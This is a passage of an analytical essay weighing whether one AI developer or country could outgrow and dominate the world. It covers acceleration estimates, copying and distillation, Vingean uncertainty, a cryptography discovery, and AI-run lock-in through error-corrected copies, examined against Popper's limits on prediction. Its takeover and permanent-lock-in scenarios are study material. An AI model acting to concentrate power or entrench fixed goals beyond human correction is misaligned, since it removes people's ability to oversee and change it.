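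The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. New evidence implied that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a chance of under 4 per cent.

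Forecasters who attach probabilities to dates can discover within months that they were wrong, which Marxists who left the timing open could not. The error also illustrates Popper's point about knowledge, since these specialists were forecasting their own field three months ahead and the pace of discovery still surprised them. That surprise happened to fit their story, but a surprise about defence or copying could count against it. Their revisions also concern when a certain kind of AI will exist, and provide little evidence about how many powers will have it.

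The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and his co-authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies took this advice, the forecast would help make itself false, as in Popper's Oedipus effect.

### How one country might outgrow the rest

A leader might not need to attack anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could simply come to produce almost everything. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger stays the same number of times as large as the smaller. But if machines can do all work, output can buy more machines, which produce more output, and growth may become faster as the economy gets bigger. Forethought models this with

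*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. The table takes *k* as 0.01 and starts one country at twice the size of another.

| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

Although both countries follow the same rule, the larger one pulls further ahead. The equation would soon give infinite output, so it can hold only for a limited period.

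Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded among themselves, they would form a larger economy. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought considers this plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Cutting off trade would be costly because no country makes everything it needs, but if output were doubling every year or faster, the leader might recover quickly.

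Forethought takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had worked out. When OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to reproduce. Competing companies also want to sell abroad. An American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent such transfers, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

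A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks technology would spread much more slowly once AIs did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and be able to leak or sell them. This is a good point about spies, but customers could still learn from a product by using it or taking it apart.

Forethought considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires 1 trillion dollars' worth of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about 400 trillion. If the company's industrial stock doubles every month, it reaches 512 trillion in nine months. If it doubles once a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, it reaches only 1.7 trillion in that time. Forethought later added that faster doubling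 had become more plausible, since the company might first make a large advance in software. In either case, the company could outgrow the world only if the government let it gain enough industrial power to challenge the government itself.

### When a lead grows faster than others can copy it

The argument comes down to a contest between feedback and copying. In a simple illustration with invented numbers, feedback makes a lead grow by a fraction *r* in each period, and copying makes it shrink by a fraction *d*:

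new lead = old lead × (1 + *r* − *d*).

If *r* is 10 per cent, the lead doubles in about 14 periods when *d* is 5 per cent and halves in about 14 when *d* is 15 per cent. If the copying rate *d* rises from 5 to 15 per cent after the lead has doubled, the lead returns to roughly its original size about 14 periods later.

Consolidation therefore requires *r* to stay above *d* until the lead is decisive. Suppose the lead has to become 100 times as large. At a net growth of 5 per cent per period, this takes 95 periods. If each period brings a 1 per cent chance of a discovery that reverses the balance, the leader has a 38 per cent chance of getting through all 95 without one. At a net growth of 55 per cent, the leader needs 11 periods and has a 90 per cent chance.

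AI that speeds up research brings discoveries closer together, so fast growth may not make the forecast safer, even though it leaves less time for surprises. If this raises the chance of a reversal to 10 per cent per period, the leader's chance of lasting 11 periods falls to 31 per cent. Popper's argument about knowledge applies to both *r* and *d*, since each depends on techniques that nobody has yet found. A forecaster can measure their current values but has to guess how long those values will last.

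### Evidence of acceleration

The best evidence on *r* comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

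The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

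Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. For AI to double the total, algorithms may have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which algorithms improve follows

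√(labour × computing power for experiments),

so tripling the rate with the same computing power requires nine times the labour. Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, and arrives at a speed-up of about ten times for researchers. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

Some philosophers had expected diminishing returns to prevent runaway progress. *Summary*, Harris's short account of David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, gives the example of computer chips, where research productivity fell about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. One slow component can also limit overall progress. Thorstad's most Popperian objection is that evidence of self-improvement at one time cannot show that it will continue indefinitely.

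METR's findings weaken the first two objections but do not refute them. Cotra's calculation includes diminishing returns, and Anthropic still accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Thorstad's point about later times still holds because the evidence covers only one company for about a year.

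A leader can speed up without lengthening its lead in months. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months behind. The leader doubles its speed, and six months later the rival reaches the same stage and doubles its own. During those six months, the gap grows from six months' worth of progress at the old pace to twelve, but the rival still reaches every level six months after the leader.

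Such a lead can become decisive without getting any longer. By Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, a six-month lead is too short if an attack takes two years to prepare and a defence takes one. If faster research cuts those times to two months and one month, six months is more than enough. Faster research across the whole industry could therefore favour a single winner, provided that somebody discovers an attack that works.

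METR's figures do not show conclusively whether Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### Evidence of copying and falling costs

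Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are evidence about *d*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid accelerating other developers. A company that expected to keep its lead whatever others learned would have less reason to redact this evidence. The redactions also mean that outsiders have to take METR's judgment partly on trust.

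Other developers can learn a good deal without seeing such secrets. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official saying Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. This disagreement matters for forecasting because American companies could reduce distillation by restricting access to their models, but they could not stop Chinese researchers from making advances of their own.

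The gap between the leaders and their followers has recently both widened and narrowed. In October Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could download and run it. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* scores it 55 on the firm's capability index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, compared this with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra, and noted that no open-weights model had come so close to the frontier before.

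Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same firm's index. The leaders had released stronger models in November, which probably explains most of the change. By another index, Kimi had taken 93 days to match an American model. Followers catch up and leaders pull away in bursts, so neither *r* nor *d* looks constant in this record.

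Published models may also make the leaders' advantage look too small. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have stronger models they have not released and use far more computing power than their customers do. A decisive lead depends on the best AI each developer can use internally.

Falling costs help followers use what they have copied. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A follower a year behind the leader can therefore run its models for about a thirteenth of what the leader paid to run equally good ones. But the leader benefits too, so falling costs don't close the gap at the frontier. If the leader can afford 1,000 automated researchers of a given ability this year, the same budget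 buys about 13,000 next year.

Theft could close the gap much faster. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method, and perhaps the model. In the simple illustration, theft would erase almost the whole lead at once, though the thief would still need enough computing power to use what it had stolen.

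### Predicting the winner without the moves

The argument has a good answer to Popper's claim that nobody can predict future knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, pointed out that someone who could predict every move of a chess program would play as well as the program, but a spectator who can't predict any of its moves can still be confident that it will win. He called this *Vingean uncertainty*, after Vernor Vinge. The cleverer an agent is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals. A forecaster can therefore expect a superintelligence to defeat everyone else without knowing anything about what it will invent.

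Chess ratings show how far a lead in strength can predict the result. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. That prediction comes from a large record of games played under fixed rules between two people of known strength. Two players with the same rating should each score 50 per cent, however strong they both are. The best chess programs draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them begin from unbalanced ones.

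The prediction that one power will win also becomes weaker as the number of rivals grows. If the favourite has a 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals and has to beat them all, its chance of winning is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, assuming the results are independent. Its chance may be lower still if the rivals can combine against it.

The rules can also change during play. Yudkowsky could reply that a more intelligent player will adapt to new rules faster, and often this will be true. But under some rules, greater intelligence helps little. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. If someone discovers a cheap and reliable defence, a leading AI's intelligence may likewise give it less of an advantage over its rivals.

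Vingean uncertainty is therefore a good answer to Popper if one agent is already far ahead and its rivals have no sure defence. But it gives no reason to expect this situation. Whether it arises depends on *r* and *d*, and on what people and AIs discover about attack and defence in the meantime.

Results from November 2026 show how hard such discoveries are to anticipate. Computer scientists have designed *lattice cryptography* to resist quantum computers. It bases encryption on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on it by an internal version of its model Claude. According to The Record's article *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

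The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems far faster than was known to be possible. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the two main American standards, but expects it to improve. A forecaster in 2025 could have predicted that AI would produce important results in cryptography. That would not have been enough to tell whether the results would help attackers or defenders, and so far they have helped both.

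Bostrom thought that encryption could make a centralised singleton harder to form, but a leading developer also needs it to protect its models from theft. A general method for breaking encryption would therefore help a leader watch its rivals and help those rivals steal its models. Anthropic found the new attack first, as one would expect of a leader, but made it public, whereas a company that wanted to dominate the world would have kept it secret.

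### From better models to power

The third step in the argument is that a lead in AI becomes a lead in power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones.

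If it takes years to gain power from better models, rivals have more time to catch up. Suppose a developer is six months ahead but needs three years to turn its models into factories, weapons or political influence. Its rivals will have equally good models long before it finishes. METR's estimate does not contradict this, because it concerns well-specified tasks, and winning a war or keeping allies is not well specified.

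Slow change in society hinders one determined leader less than it hinders general prosperity. Hospitals, courts and small businesses all have to adapt before AI transforms a country's economy. An AI developer that wants an advantage needs to reorganise only itself, and Anthropic seems to have changed its research a great deal within a year. Cyberattacks might also require few new factories. The protection that slow change gives therefore depends on whether the decisive advantage comes from software or from physical industry.

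### Whether the leader could stay in power for ever

Past rulers died, and their successors often wanted something else. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove this cause of change. *Lock-in* means fixing some feature of the world, such as a ruler's goals, so that it lasts for an extremely long time. An AI does not age, and people could store an exact record of its goals, keep many copies of the AI in different places, and replace any copy whose goals had changed.

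Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, independently of the others. With a single copy, the record is lost about once in 100 checks. With five copies and a majority vote, it is lost only if three or more are corrupted before the same check, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. With eleven copies, the record is lost about once in two billion checks. The copies protect against random damage, but not against a mistake that was in the record from the start, because every copy would repeat it.

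Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AIs and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They argued only that this is possible. This conditional prediction fits Popper's requirements fairly well, since engineers already use error correction and can test how well it works.

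Bostrom points out that a badly run state may lose a war or fall behind its neighbours, or its people may emigrate or copy a better system abroad. None of these dangers would exist in a world with one power. The short lives of past empires are therefore weak evidence that an AI-run singleton would fall. Their record of collapse is also a trend, and it depends on conditions that a singleton might abolish.

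Forethought adds that a leader could make its advantage last by taking resources in space. On Earth, a leader will eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others can then catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country has 90 per cent of world output when it becomes possible to use the rest, and takes 90 per cent of that too, it will stay ahead even after everyone has the same technology.

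Permanent control would still have to survive every discovery made under it. If the ruler's own AIs kept doing research, they could not know in advance what they would find, because Popper proved that no predictor can predict all its own results. The ruler could make surprises rarer by forbidding research, but it would have to do so before anyone found a way around its surveillance. It would also give up discoveries that might protect it from dangers it had not thought of, including flaws in its own design.
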